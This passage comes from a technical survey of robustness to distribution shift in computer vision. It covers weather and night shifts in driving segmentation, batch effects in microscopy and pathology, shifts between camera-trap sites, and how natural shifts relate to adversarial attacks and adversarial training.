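NP doubled the score in fog without lowering it on clear images. It also slightly outperformed the best domain adaptation method in the comparison, which scored 43.3 after training on unlabelled foggy images. An extended version, NP+, applies more noise to channels whose means vary more between images. NP+ reached 46.3 when combined with colour changes and blur.

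NP only matched ordinary colour changes and blur on BDD100K. Simulated fog suits NP unusually well because, at any one distance, it amounts to a style change. The real photographs in BDD100K also differ from Cityscapes in camera, place and traffic, and NP does not reproduce those differences.

NP also helped with real darkness. A detector trained on BDD100K's daytime images scored 31.4 on the dataset's night images with ordinary training, 36.2 with NP and 36.8 with NP+. The task was much harder when the camera also changed, and ordinary detectors trained on images from the front-left or front-right camera of Waymo's vehicles scored below 20 on BDD100K at night. These experiments do not test rain or real fog separately, so the fog result still needs confirmation outside simulation.

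For segmentation, NP was only slightly better than selective whitening, the best earlier method. After training on GTAV, NP averaged 42.95 mIoU across GTAV and four unseen datasets, compared with 42.50 for selective whitening.

### Foundation backbones on the same streets

Larger gains came from replacing the backbone. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained segmentation models on several foundation backbones, including DINOv2, which was pre-trained on 142 million unlabelled images. With DINOv2-Large frozen, they trained only the part that turns features into a segmentation. After training on GTAV, this model averaged 65.6 mIoU on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, compared with 37.4 for a ResNet-50 with AdvStyle. DINOv2's pre-training images probably included many real streets.

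Training all of DINOv2-Large on GTAV reduced the average to 61.7. The network fitted the game images better but did worse on real streets. However, full training beat freezing for EVA02-Large and Radio-Giant. Radio-Giant, a backbone distilled from several foundation models, scored 66.4 with full training and 61.0 when frozen.

Wei and colleagues propose a compromise called Rein-G, which leaves the backbone's weights unchanged but corrects its features between layers. If $f_i$ holds the features after layer $i$, with one vector for each patch of the image, the next layer receives a corrected version:

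$$f_{i+1}=L_{i+1}(f_i+\Delta f_i).$$

To compute the correction, Rein-G compares each patch with 100 learned vectors, called tokens. The similarities are

$$S_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_iT_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right),$$

where $T_i$ holds the tokens and $c$ is the number of features per patch. The softmax makes each patch's similarities sum to 1. Rein-G then discards the first token, so the remaining weights can sum to almost zero. This lets a patch whose features already suit the task keep them nearly unchanged. A small network, shared by all layers, turns the weighted tokens into the correction.

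For DINOv2-Large, Rein-G trains 3 million parameters in addition to the segmentation head, compared with 304 million in full training. With GTAV as the training data, it raised the average to 67.5. It also beat both freezing and full training on this test with every backbone on which Wei and colleagues tried all three methods.

Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine two frozen backbones, CLIP and DINOv2. Their method, SIFR, uses a Fourier transform to split feature maps into smooth variation (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), then learns which frequencies to strengthen or weaken. It also normalises the features in the decoder, the part that produces the segmentation:

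$$\tilde D=\frac{D-\mu_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}.$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the low frequencies alone, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an ordinary low-pass filter, this differs from instance normalisation only in the divisor, because the filter leaves a channel's mean (its zero-frequency component) unchanged. If low frequencies account for 64% of a channel's variance, the divisor is 0.8 times the usual one and the normalised channel has a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.

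In an ablation with Cityscapes as the source, Bai and colleagues report an average of 73.0 for their normalisation and 72.6 for plain instance normalisation. This small lead needs confirmation because two of their ablation tables list identical Mapillary scores and averages for three pairs of different experiments, and in one table those averages do not match the individual scores.

The next table compares models on the same target datasets. The first three columns of scores are for models trained on GTAV, and the last two are for models trained on Cityscapes.

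| Model | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective whitening, ResNet | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| DINOv2-Large, frozen | 68.1 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 63.5 | 75.4 |
| Rein-G, Radio-Giant | 71.9 | 62.9 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 76.9 |
| SIFR, CLIP and DINOv2 | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

Changing the backbone raised the average score of models trained on GTAV by about 28 points, and later methods added only about three more. SIFR does best when trained on Cityscapes. When trained on GTAV, it averages 68.6, slightly below the 68.8 that Rein-G reached a year earlier with a giant backbone.

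More varied synthetic data also helped. When Wei and colleagues added two other collections of rendered streets, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn, to GTAV, the average score of Rein-G with DINOv2-Large rose from 67.5 to 71.6.

All these models use a fixed list of 19 classes. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) also test on objects absent from the training labels. They train on seven classes, such as road, person and car, then give the network the names of others, such as traffic cone or railway. The network compares each image patch with the text for each class. In bad conditions these comparisons become noisy, and the text for "sky" may match parts of the street.

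Their method, S²-Corr, cleans up the comparisons by moving across the image patch by patch while keeping a running summary:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ describes the comparison at the current patch, $A_t$ sets how much of the old summary to keep, and $B_t$ sets how much of the new information to keep. If $A_t$ were fixed at 0.8, a patch ten steps back would retain only 11% of its weight, so the effect of an error would fade quickly over later patches.

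S²-Corr, with an EVA02-Large backbone, was trained on Cityscapes with labels for seven of the usual 19 classes. Tested on all 19, it scored 54.3 on ACDC, 53.1 on BDD100K and 60.0 on Mapillary. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the other 12 classes had no training labels. On 10 road-work classes, including workers, cones and barriers, it scored 41.9.

The source domain still mattered with this backbone, and training on street scenes helped more than training with a larger vocabulary. CAT-Seg, the method on which S²-Corr builds, averaged 49.3 on the three street collections after training on 2,975 Cityscapes images with seven classes, but only about 32 after training on 118,000 everyday images with 171 classes.

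### Style augmentation on strong backbones

Wei and colleagues also added AdvStyle to DINOv2-Large, a direct test of whether style augmentation still helps. The scores are averages over three target datasets: Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary when the source is synthetic, and ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary when the source is Cityscapes.

| Source | Backbone | Without AdvStyle | With AdvStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
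| GTAV | Frozen | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| GTAV | Fully trained | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Three synthetic sets | Frozen | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Three synthetic sets | Fully trained | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| Cityscapes | Frozen | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| Cityscapes | Fully trained | 68.7 | 69.5 |

AdvStyle had added 10 points to a ResNet-50 trained on GTAV. Here it added 0.2 to 0.6 points with a frozen backbone and 0.8 to 2.0 with full training, but each fully trained model still scored below the frozen one without AdvStyle. The augmentation apparently prevents some of the damage that fine-tuning does to DINOv2, though less than freezing the weights does.

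The gains with a frozen backbone are small enough to be due to chance. In a different experiment on ACDC, Li and colleagues repeated each training run three times and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.4 points between runs. But an average over three datasets should vary less than that, and AdvStyle's gains are consistently positive.

Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding AdvStyle to CAT-Seg with a smaller EVA02 backbone. On the 19-class tests, the average score fell from 43.5 to 41.7 when the model was trained on Cityscapes and rose from 43.9 to 44.5 when it was trained on GTAV. On the tests with additional classes, the average fell with both training sets. Two of the researchers, Zhong and Sebe, helped invent AdvStyle, so a bias against it is unlikely.

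None of these studies applied AdvStyle to DINOv3. Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence: they altered textures within each class on a DINOv3 backbone and gained 1.3 to 2.0 points. But their method also trains on images from the target domain, so the result does not show that changing feature statistics would help without such images.

### What images of the target add

Li and colleagues' Intra-Class Mixing (ICM) adapts a network from Cityscapes to ACDC using ACDC's training images without their labels. A slowly updated copy of the network, the teacher, predicts a class for every pixel. ICM divides the image into 64 patches and finds those where the teacher is uncertain between two classes. It then overwrites pixels in these patches with pixels of the same predicted class from patches where the teacher is confident.

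ICM may, for example, replace a murky piece of sidewalk with a clearer piece from the same picture. The network has to give the altered image the same labels as before. ICM replaces pieces only for classes without a distinctive shape, such as road, sky and vegetation, because mixing pieces of people or vehicles would destroy the shape that identifies them.

ICM scored 75.7 on the ACDC test set, 1.9 points above the best earlier method in its comparison, which omits *Rein++*. With DINOv2 backbones, *Rein++* reports 77.6 for Rein-G, which uses no ACDC images in training, and 77.7 to 78.4 for Rein-A, its adaptation method. ICM uses a smaller backbone, so its lower score does not show that its mixing is worse.

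For DINOv2 models trained on clear streets, unlabelled bad-weather images seem to add little. Unlabelled target images help much more from GTAV to Cityscapes, where Rein-G with DINOv2-Large scored 70.7 and Rein-A, which uses such images, scored 76.9. Part of this difference may come from the two methods' different losses and batch sizes. On ACDC, though, strong generalisation methods now match or exceed many adaptation methods, whereas in 2021 a network trained on Cityscapes alone scored 38.0 and the adaptation method FDA reached only 45.7.

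### Scores by condition and by class

Scores on ACDC differ greatly between conditions, which the average hides. HGFormer, a transformer from 2023, scored 52.7 at night, 68.6 in snow, 69.9 in fog and 72.0 in rain. Wei and colleagues report that Rein-G scored 70.6 at night, 79.5 in snow, 76.4 in fog and 78.2 in rain. Bai and colleagues report that SIFR scored 57.9 at night, 75.3 in snow, 83.7 in fog and 74.2 in rain.

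These results don't provide a sound basis for ranking Rein-G against SIFR. Bai and colleagues list the original Rein at 55.9 at night, nearly 15 points below the night score that Rein's inventors report for Rein-G. The changes in Rein-G can't plausibly explain the gap, since they raised the overall ACDC validation score only from 71.1 to 71.9 with DINOv2-Large. The two studies probably used different settings, or one of the tables contains an error. Both studies still found night to be the hardest condition.

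Darkness also makes camera images noisy, and foundation backbones are not always robust to noise. Wei and colleagues tested Rein-G on Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions at the highest strength. It scored 79.5 in simulated fog but 6.2 with Gaussian noise, where HGFormer scored 27.2. The two models' average scores over 16 corruptions were almost equal (60.0 and 59.4).

Averaging over classes can hide failures too. If the score for people falls from 80 to 40 and the other 18 classes stay the same, mIoU falls by only 2.1 points. The table below therefore gives scores for some classes that matter for safety. The first three score columns are for ACDC, and the last is for Dark Zurich, a collection of night scenes to which Rein-A adapted separately.

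| Class | Cityscapes training only, 2021 | ICM | Rein-A, DINOv2-Large | Rein-A at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 43.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| Traffic light | 33.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 59.8 |
| Traffic sign | 27.7 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 69.0 |
| Motorcycle | 26.2 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| Bicycle | 35.8 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 44.7 |
| Average of all 19 classes | 38.0 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 70.9 |

Models have improved since 2021, including at recognising people, but serious weaknesses remain. At night, Rein-A averaged 70.9 but scored only 44.7 on bicycles and 59.8 on traffic lights. Scores for rare classes are uncertain, since Dark Zurich has only 201 finely labelled images. ICM scored 60.4 on riders, well below its score for people on foot. Li and colleagues suspect that ICM is less effective on very dark nights, when even sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

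Even the score for people counts pixels, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians a network missed. Suppose one pedestrian close to the car covers 5,000 pixels and ten distant ones cover 100 pixels each. A network that marks the near one perfectly and misses the other ten scores 5,000/6,000, or 83%. A safety test would need to count missed people by distance and lighting.

### From a single frame to a vehicle

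All these scores treat each image separately, but a vehicle receives a stream of them. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the same person in five consecutive frames is 0.03%. If all the errors come from fog that hides the person throughout, the chance remains 20%. The frame score is the same in both cases. ACDC's labelled images can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

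Processing speed also matters, because a slower model could detect an obstacle too late even if it has a higher mIoU. Zhao and colleagues measured 5.7 frames per second for CAT-Seg and 18.3 for S²-Corr, using a list of 150 class names. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres in the time CAT-Seg takes to process one frame, and 0.8 metres in the time S²-Corr takes.

Many vehicles also carry other sensors, such as lidar and radar. Lidar works in darkness because it supplies its own light, but fog scatters its beam. Radar penetrates fog but gives a coarser picture. If the camera misses a car that radar reliably detects, the error may have no consequence. Missing a pedestrian is more serious if radar misses the same person. This risk depends on how often the sensors' errors coincide, so estimating it requires simultaneous recordings from all of them.

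The consequence of an error also depends on the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's speed and path. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 63 metres from 80 km/h. If the network first recognises a pedestrian at 40 metres, the car can stop in time from 50 km/h but not from 80 km/h. Slowing down in fog can therefore prevent a collision without any improvement in the network.

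The planner needs a measure of the network's uncertainty to slow the vehicle at the right time. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore propose a second ACDC test in which the network also outputs its confidence for every pixel. Unlike the usual mIoU, which ignores confidence, the new score rewards high confidence in regions that people can identify from the image and low confidence in the invalid regions, which they cannot. With these confidence values, a vehicle could treat a dark patch beside the road as a possible pedestrian even if the most likely class is vegetation.

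The same chain of causes limits what regulators can learn about training methods from investigating camera-based driving in poor visibility. A crash in fog or glare may result from a dirty lens, a recognition error, a planner that did not slow down, or a driver who did not take over. To attribute a crash to training, investigators would have to run the recorded images through networks that differ only in how they were trained, then simulate how the vehicle would have responded to each network's output.

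## Microscopes, hospital scanners and wildlife cameras

Laboratory images allow a cleaner test of distribution shift than driving scenes do. Two cities differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely trace a lower score to one cause. When a biologist repeats an experiment with the same cells and treatments, a consistent change in the images comes from how the work was done. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, includes images like these, as well as tissue slides from several hospitals and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

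### Cell images from a new experiment

The RxRx1 dataset contains fluorescence microscope images of four types of human cells. The classifier has to identify each sample's genetic treatment from the image, choosing from 1,139 labels. The images come from 51 experimental batches, each a group of culture plates processed at about the same time. Technicians try to keep temperature, humidity and reagent concentration constant, but small differences remain and can alter both the colours in the images and the cells themselves.

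Tong and colleagues designed ABRA (Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation) for this shift. For a feature map $X$ with channel mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a group of images from one plate, it computes

$$X'=(\sigma+\varepsilon_\sigma K_\sigma)\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu+\varepsilon_\mu K_\mu,\qquad \varepsilon_\mu,\varepsilon_\sigma\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

$K_\mu$ and $K_\sigma$ hold one learned number per channel and play the role of the widths in ASA. Training alternates between two steps. The first freezes the network and updates $K$ by gradient ascent on the loss. The second fixes $K$ and trains the network on both the original and the changed features.

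An unrestrained search can make the features of different treatments indistinguishable, which Tong and colleagues call representation collapse. ABRA counters this with the consistency penalty described earlier and a margin loss called ArcFace. ArcFace represents each class by a direction in feature space and adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image's features and the direction of its true class. For example, if the angle is 60° and the margin is 20°, the loss uses 80°, so the network has to bring the image closer to its class. ABRA still needs ordinary cross-entropy, and its accuracy stayed below 13% when cross-entropy was removed.

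ABRA works best at its deepest position, possibly because batch normalisation subtracts any shift that all the images in a group share, so later layers could undo a change made earlier in the network.

The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50. It includes AdaBN, which recomputes the normalisation statistics from the new images. The last two columns are for RxRx1-WILDS, which reduces the original six colour channels to three.

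| Method | RxRx1, new batches | WILDS, new batches | WILDS, familiar batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 28.7 | 34.1 |
| ASA | 71.3 | 21.2 | 25.4 |
| DSU | 72.6 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| ABRA | 74.6 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
| AdaBN | 86.0 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| ABRA with AdaBN | 87.0 | 39.3 | 41.0 |

ABRA beats ERM, DSU and ASA on all three tests, but its 10.9-point lead over ERM on new WILDS batches probably makes it look better than it is. Tong and colleagues train with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. On the public WILDS leaderboard, ERM with CutMix scores 38.4, only 1.2 points below ABRA, and the best earlier entry scores 39.2.

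On the six-channel images, AdaBN gains 15.7 points over ERM and ABRA gains 4.3. Combining the two gains one more point than AdaBN alone. The difference is largest for the hardest cell type, U2OS, where ERM scores 29.9, ABRA 40.1 and AdaBN 61.6. AdaBN is the obvious first choice for anyone who can collect a plate of new images before classifying them.

### Why re-estimated statistics work

Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), introduced in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), replaces the stored averages of ordinary batch normalisation with the mean $\mu^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma^t$ of the target images:

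$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu^t}{\sigma^t}+\beta.$$

The method leaves the learned weights, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, unchanged and needs no target labels. It does need target images, so it is a form of adaptation, not strict domain generalisation.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a stronger dye multiplies every value by 1.5 and adds 1. A value of 7 becomes 11.5, and its normalised value under the stored statistics rises from 1 to 3.25. AdaBN instead uses the new images' mean of 8.5 and standard deviation of 3, which gives $(11.5-8.5)/3=1$, the original normalised value. AdaBN cancels any positive multiplier and any added constant that apply to the whole batch, so it can correct a change far larger than any that a style search covered in training.

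Instance normalisation would also cancel the dye's effect, but it removes each image's own mean and contrast. AdaBN keeps the differences in mean and contrast between images of the same batch, so cells that a treatment makes brighter than their neighbours on the plate remain brighter after normalisation.

RxRx1 suits this method unusually well because every experimental batch contains the same treatments in equal proportions. Differences in statistics between batches therefore cannot come from the mix of treatments.

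### When re-estimated statistics mislead

The estimates are noisy when the batch contains few images. If a channel's mean varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average is 0.09 for 128 independent images and 0.35 for 8. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy fell severely at a batch size of 8 and varied widely between runs. A laboratory that photographs hundreds of wells at once can use large batches, but a clinic that has to classify one image immediately cannot. ABRA without AdaBN makes the same predictions whatever the batch size.

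Combining several domains in one batch also causes errors. If a channel averages 3 on one plate and 7 on another, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 5, which is wrong for both. This probably explains why a leaderboard entry that re-estimates statistics scores only 20.1 on new WILDS batches, about half of what AdaBN achieves with one plate at a time. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) also reports no gain from re-estimation on RxRx1, where the test split mixes experimental batches.

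A change in class proportions is harder to notice. Suppose a channel averages 8 on tumour tissue and 4 on healthy tissue, and training uses equal numbers of both. The mean is 6, so a network that treats values above the mean as signs of tumour has a cut-off of 6. At a hospital where only 10% of the images show tumours, the mean falls to 4.4. AdaBN lowers the cut-off to 4.4 as well, so a healthy image with a value of 5 now counts as tumour, although the stain and scanner are the same. If a batch contains no tumours, about half of the healthy images may exceed the cut-off.

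The WILDS tests cannot reveal this failure in cell images or tissue slides, because both datasets have balanced classes. A hospital would have to test re-estimation at its own, much lower tumour rate and control which images enter the batch, since someone who can add images can manipulate the statistics.

Combining ABRA with AdaBN can also reduce performance, since the combination scores slightly below either method alone on new WILDS batches. Tong and colleagues found that the normalisation statistics shifted less between training and test images in the WILDS version of the dataset than in the original, and they recommend combining the methods only when this shift is large. Their advice is based on two versions of one dataset, which also differ in their number of colour channels.

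### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS contains small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread there. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and the fifth the test data. Pathologists make tissue visible with two stains, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. Laboratories prepare and apply the stains differently, and scanners record colours differently. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows examples of the same tissue class in which patches from one centre are markedly more purple than those from another.

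In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) trained a network without augmentation, and its accuracy was 89.3% at familiar hospitals but 65.2% at a new one. Adding Stain Color Jitter, which separates each image into its haematoxylin and eosin components and randomly varies them, raised accuracy at the new hospital to 90.5%. The best general-purpose method they tested reached 75.3%.

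Stain jitter is essentially random style augmentation with a better choice of what to vary. It changes quantities that differ between laboratories, whereas MixStyle and AdvStyle change whatever channels the image or network has. It needs no adversarial search, but designing it requires knowing how the slides are made.

*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a more general style change. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with amplitudes that give each wave's strength and phases that give its position. The method mixes the amplitudes of two images and keeps the phases of one, which mostly preserves that image's outlines. The amplitude at zero frequency determines a channel's mean, and the other amplitudes together determine its variance, so the mixing changes both statistics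 as well as the balance between coarse and fine detail.

Amplitude mixing raised accuracy at the new hospital from 91.4% to 95.3%, and the full method, which also blends pixels, reached 96.3%. Amplitude mixing raised accuracy at familiar hospitals even more, from 92.3% to 98.5%, so part of the gain is a general improvement in accuracy. The method also uses unlabelled target images, which makes it domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. Neither study tested MixStyle, DSU or an adversarial style search on these slides, so the evidence supports style changes in general but doesn't show whether a search would improve accuracy further.

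Large pre-trained models have reduced the problem on this benchmark. A large CLIP model fine-tuned by Gao and colleagues scored 96.0% at the new hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. Broader tests of models pre-trained on tissue slides are less reassuring. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that ten such models vary widely in robustness. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that scanner bias persists. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a test of 20 models across 34 medical centres also found sensitivity to differences unrelated to biology.

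That work also cites an experiment in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed largely stable. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted. Suppose a classifier gives two tumours scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and two healthy samples 0.3 and 0.2 on one scanner, and every score halves on a second scanner. Both tumours still rank above the healthy samples, so the AUC is unchanged, but a hospital that flags scores above 0.5 would now miss both tumours.

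*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* proposes training a small number of added weights on patches of the same tissue under different stains and scanners, so that matching patches get similar features. The method needs no diagnostic labels. Because the pairs are real, the network learns from actual scanner differences rather than from guesses at plausible styles.

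### Camera traps at new sites

Wildlife camera sites differ in much more than colour, and nobody can photograph the same animal in the same pose at two of them. *WILDS* lists differences in illumination, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequencies of species. Its iWildCam task uses macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results, so rare species count as much as common ones.

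Without augmentation, Gao and colleagues' network scored 46.5 at familiar cameras and 30.2 at new ones. Their augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto another background, taken only from a camera that has also recorded that species. The table compares new-site results for both tasks. The units differ, so improvements are best compared within a column.

| Training | Tissue, new hospital (accuracy) | Animals, new cameras (macro F1) |
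|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| Best general method | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| Stain jitter or background pasting | 90.5 | 36.5 |
| CLIP | 96.0 | 43.5 |
| CLIP with the same augmentation | 97.1 | 45.5 |

Stain jitter raised accuracy at the new hospital to the original level at familiar hospitals. For animals, background pasting closed less than half of the gap between familiar and new cameras. Even CLIP with pasting scored 45.5 at new cameras, compared with 56.6 at familiar ones.

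Backgrounds are difficult to handle because some features, such as vegetation, help to identify an animal, while others, such as the position of a particular tree, do not. An elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest, so the vegetation helps to identify a blurred animal. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from all cameras, the score was 34.7, 1.8 points lower than with matched backgrounds.

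They also analysed a linear model in which each site has $p$ attributes, some useful and some accidental. With $D$ training sites, fewer than $p$, and unlimited images from each, the expected error beyond that of the best possible model is at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right),$$

where $C$ is the excess error of a model that ignores all site attributes. With 200 sites and 500 attributes, ordinary training is left with at least 60% of $C$, however many photographs each camera takes. Randomising only the accidental attributes leaves fewer to learn, so the same number of sites can suffice. Randomising all of them leaves the error at $C$ because the useful ones disappear too.

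Style augmentation randomises colour and contrast, which account for much of the accidental variation between laboratories but little of that between camera sites. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, amplitude mixing raised the score at new cameras from 31.2 to 34.2, but it raised the score at familiar cameras more, from 46.4 to 51.3, so the gap widened. On TerraIncognita, as noted earlier, MixStyle scored below ERM.

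Current systems remove much of the background by cropping. A general detector finds the animal, and a second network classifies the species from the crop. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026), classifying crops instead of whole images improved macro F1 by around 25% in a large comparison.

Fergus fine-tuned an open European classifier, DeepFaune, on 28 British classes and tested it on 20,212 volunteer photographs. The fine-tuned model scored 88.8%, compared with 56.5% for the latest original DeepFaune, which has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels. When Fergus scored both models with DeepFaune's coarser labels, the original was slightly ahead, at 91.4%. The regional training therefore mainly taught the model local distinctions. Starting from the newer DeepFaune, built on DINOv3, raised the regional model's score to 90.6% with no new data.

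A single site also changes over time. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-like model for biology, on cropped images from 546 camera traps. The model received a list of the species expected at each site but no fine-tuning. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

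For 20 of the traps, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned this model on each trap's past images and compared it with the original on images from the following period. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from 75.8% to 53.2%, because some species had hardly appeared in the earlier images and both backgrounds and animal populations had changed. Training fewer weights and compensating for rare species raised the average to 82.2%. Labelled images from the same camera can therefore make a model worse if they come from a different period and the training does not correct for the imbalance between species.

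## Natural shifts compared with deliberate attacks

An attacker searches for a classifier's weak points, whereas a natural shift such as a change in weather does not target them. The search is easier with more access to the network. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the network's weights, defences and training data, from black-box attackers, who can only submit images and read the outputs. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to an image, and a black-box attacker can estimate that gradient from enough outputs. An attacker can also compute the change on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet classifiers and found that such changes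 often transfer, though less between convolutional networks and transformers than within either family.

Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas fog does not change in response to a better network. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* that many defences worked by distorting the gradients that attacks followed. Later attacks got round these defences, some without using gradients at all.

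Robustness therefore has two different measures. For natural shifts, what matters is how often the model fails on the changes that occur. For attacks, it is whether any available change makes it fail. Ibrahim and colleagues score a defence against a set of attacks $\mathcal{D}$ by

$$R=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\ell_{01}\big(\theta,D(x),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_{01}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it. If three attacks each fool a network on 30% of images, its accuracy is 70% against any one of them, but it may be as low as 10% against someone who can try all three.

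### Why neither robustness implies the other

Take a detector for one-channel images of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It computes the score $s(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$ and reports an object if the score is positive. Half of its 50,176 weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, so they sum to zero, and there is no bias. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ gives

$$s(ax+b)=a\,s(x)+b\sum_i w_i=a\,s(x).$$

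The sign never changes, so the detector withstands every such change in brightness and contrast, as long as no pixel value is clipped at 0 or 1.

Now let an attacker change each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising the others moves the score by

$$50{,}176\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx1.97.$$

If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.56, so the attacker can reverse nearly every answer. Random noise of the same size is almost harmless, because moving each pixel up or down by 1/255 at random typically changes the score by 0.009. The attacker changes the score by 224 times as much because all the small changes push it in the same direction.

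A detector can also withstand small attacks but fail under a natural shift. Suppose a second detector reports "day" if the mean pixel value is above 0.5. Pixel changes of up to 8/255 can move the mean by at most 0.031, so no attack within that bound can change the answer for an image with a mean of 0.6. Darkening the whole image by 0.2 (51/255) lowers the mean to 0.4 and reverses the answer. Neither kind of robustness therefore implies the other, and only experiments can show how they are related in real networks.

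### Adversarial training tested on unseen domains

Alhamoud and colleagues measured robustness to natural shifts and to deliberate attacks on the same networks. They took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on several domains and tested them on another. For adversarial training, half of the loss came from clean images and half from images altered by five steps of projected gradient ascent, with a bound of 2/255. They selected models on held-out source images and averaged the results over four runs.

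The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with the same bound of 2/255. The results are for the unseen target, except in the last column, which is for the source domains.

| Data | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial | Attacked, adversarial (source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
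| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 0.3 | 56.7 | 76.0 |
| Office-Home | 58.9 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 52.3 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 58.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 52.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.1 | 61.0 | 83.3 |

On PACS, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by five percentage points in the target domain, from which the model had seen no images in training, but raised accuracy under attack there from almost zero to 56.7%. On all four object and animal datasets, clean accuracy fell by a larger proportion in the target domain than in the source domains. On PACS, it fell by 6% of its original value in the target and 2% in the sources.

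On the camera-trap images in TerraIncognita, the protection from adversarial training largely failed to transfer to new cameras. Among images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly when clean, it withstood the attack on about 74% at the source cameras but only 14% at new ones. On PACS, the corresponding figures for source and new domains were 82% and 75%. The network was also less accurate on clean TerraIncognita images from new cameras.

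The researchers also tried TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the predictions for a clean image and its altered copy. On PACS, it raised target accuracy under attack slightly further, to 58.0%, but lowered clean accuracy to 72.3%. With a bound of 2/255, TRADES was more robust than the simpler method on both the source and target domains of all four datasets. With a bound of 4/255, the method that was more robust on the source domains was also more robust on the targets in three of the four datasets. Source robustness is thus a reasonable guide for choosing between methods on one dataset, but it is little help in predicting how well the protection will transfer on a different dataset, since Office-Home and TerraIncognita had almost the same source accuracy under attack.

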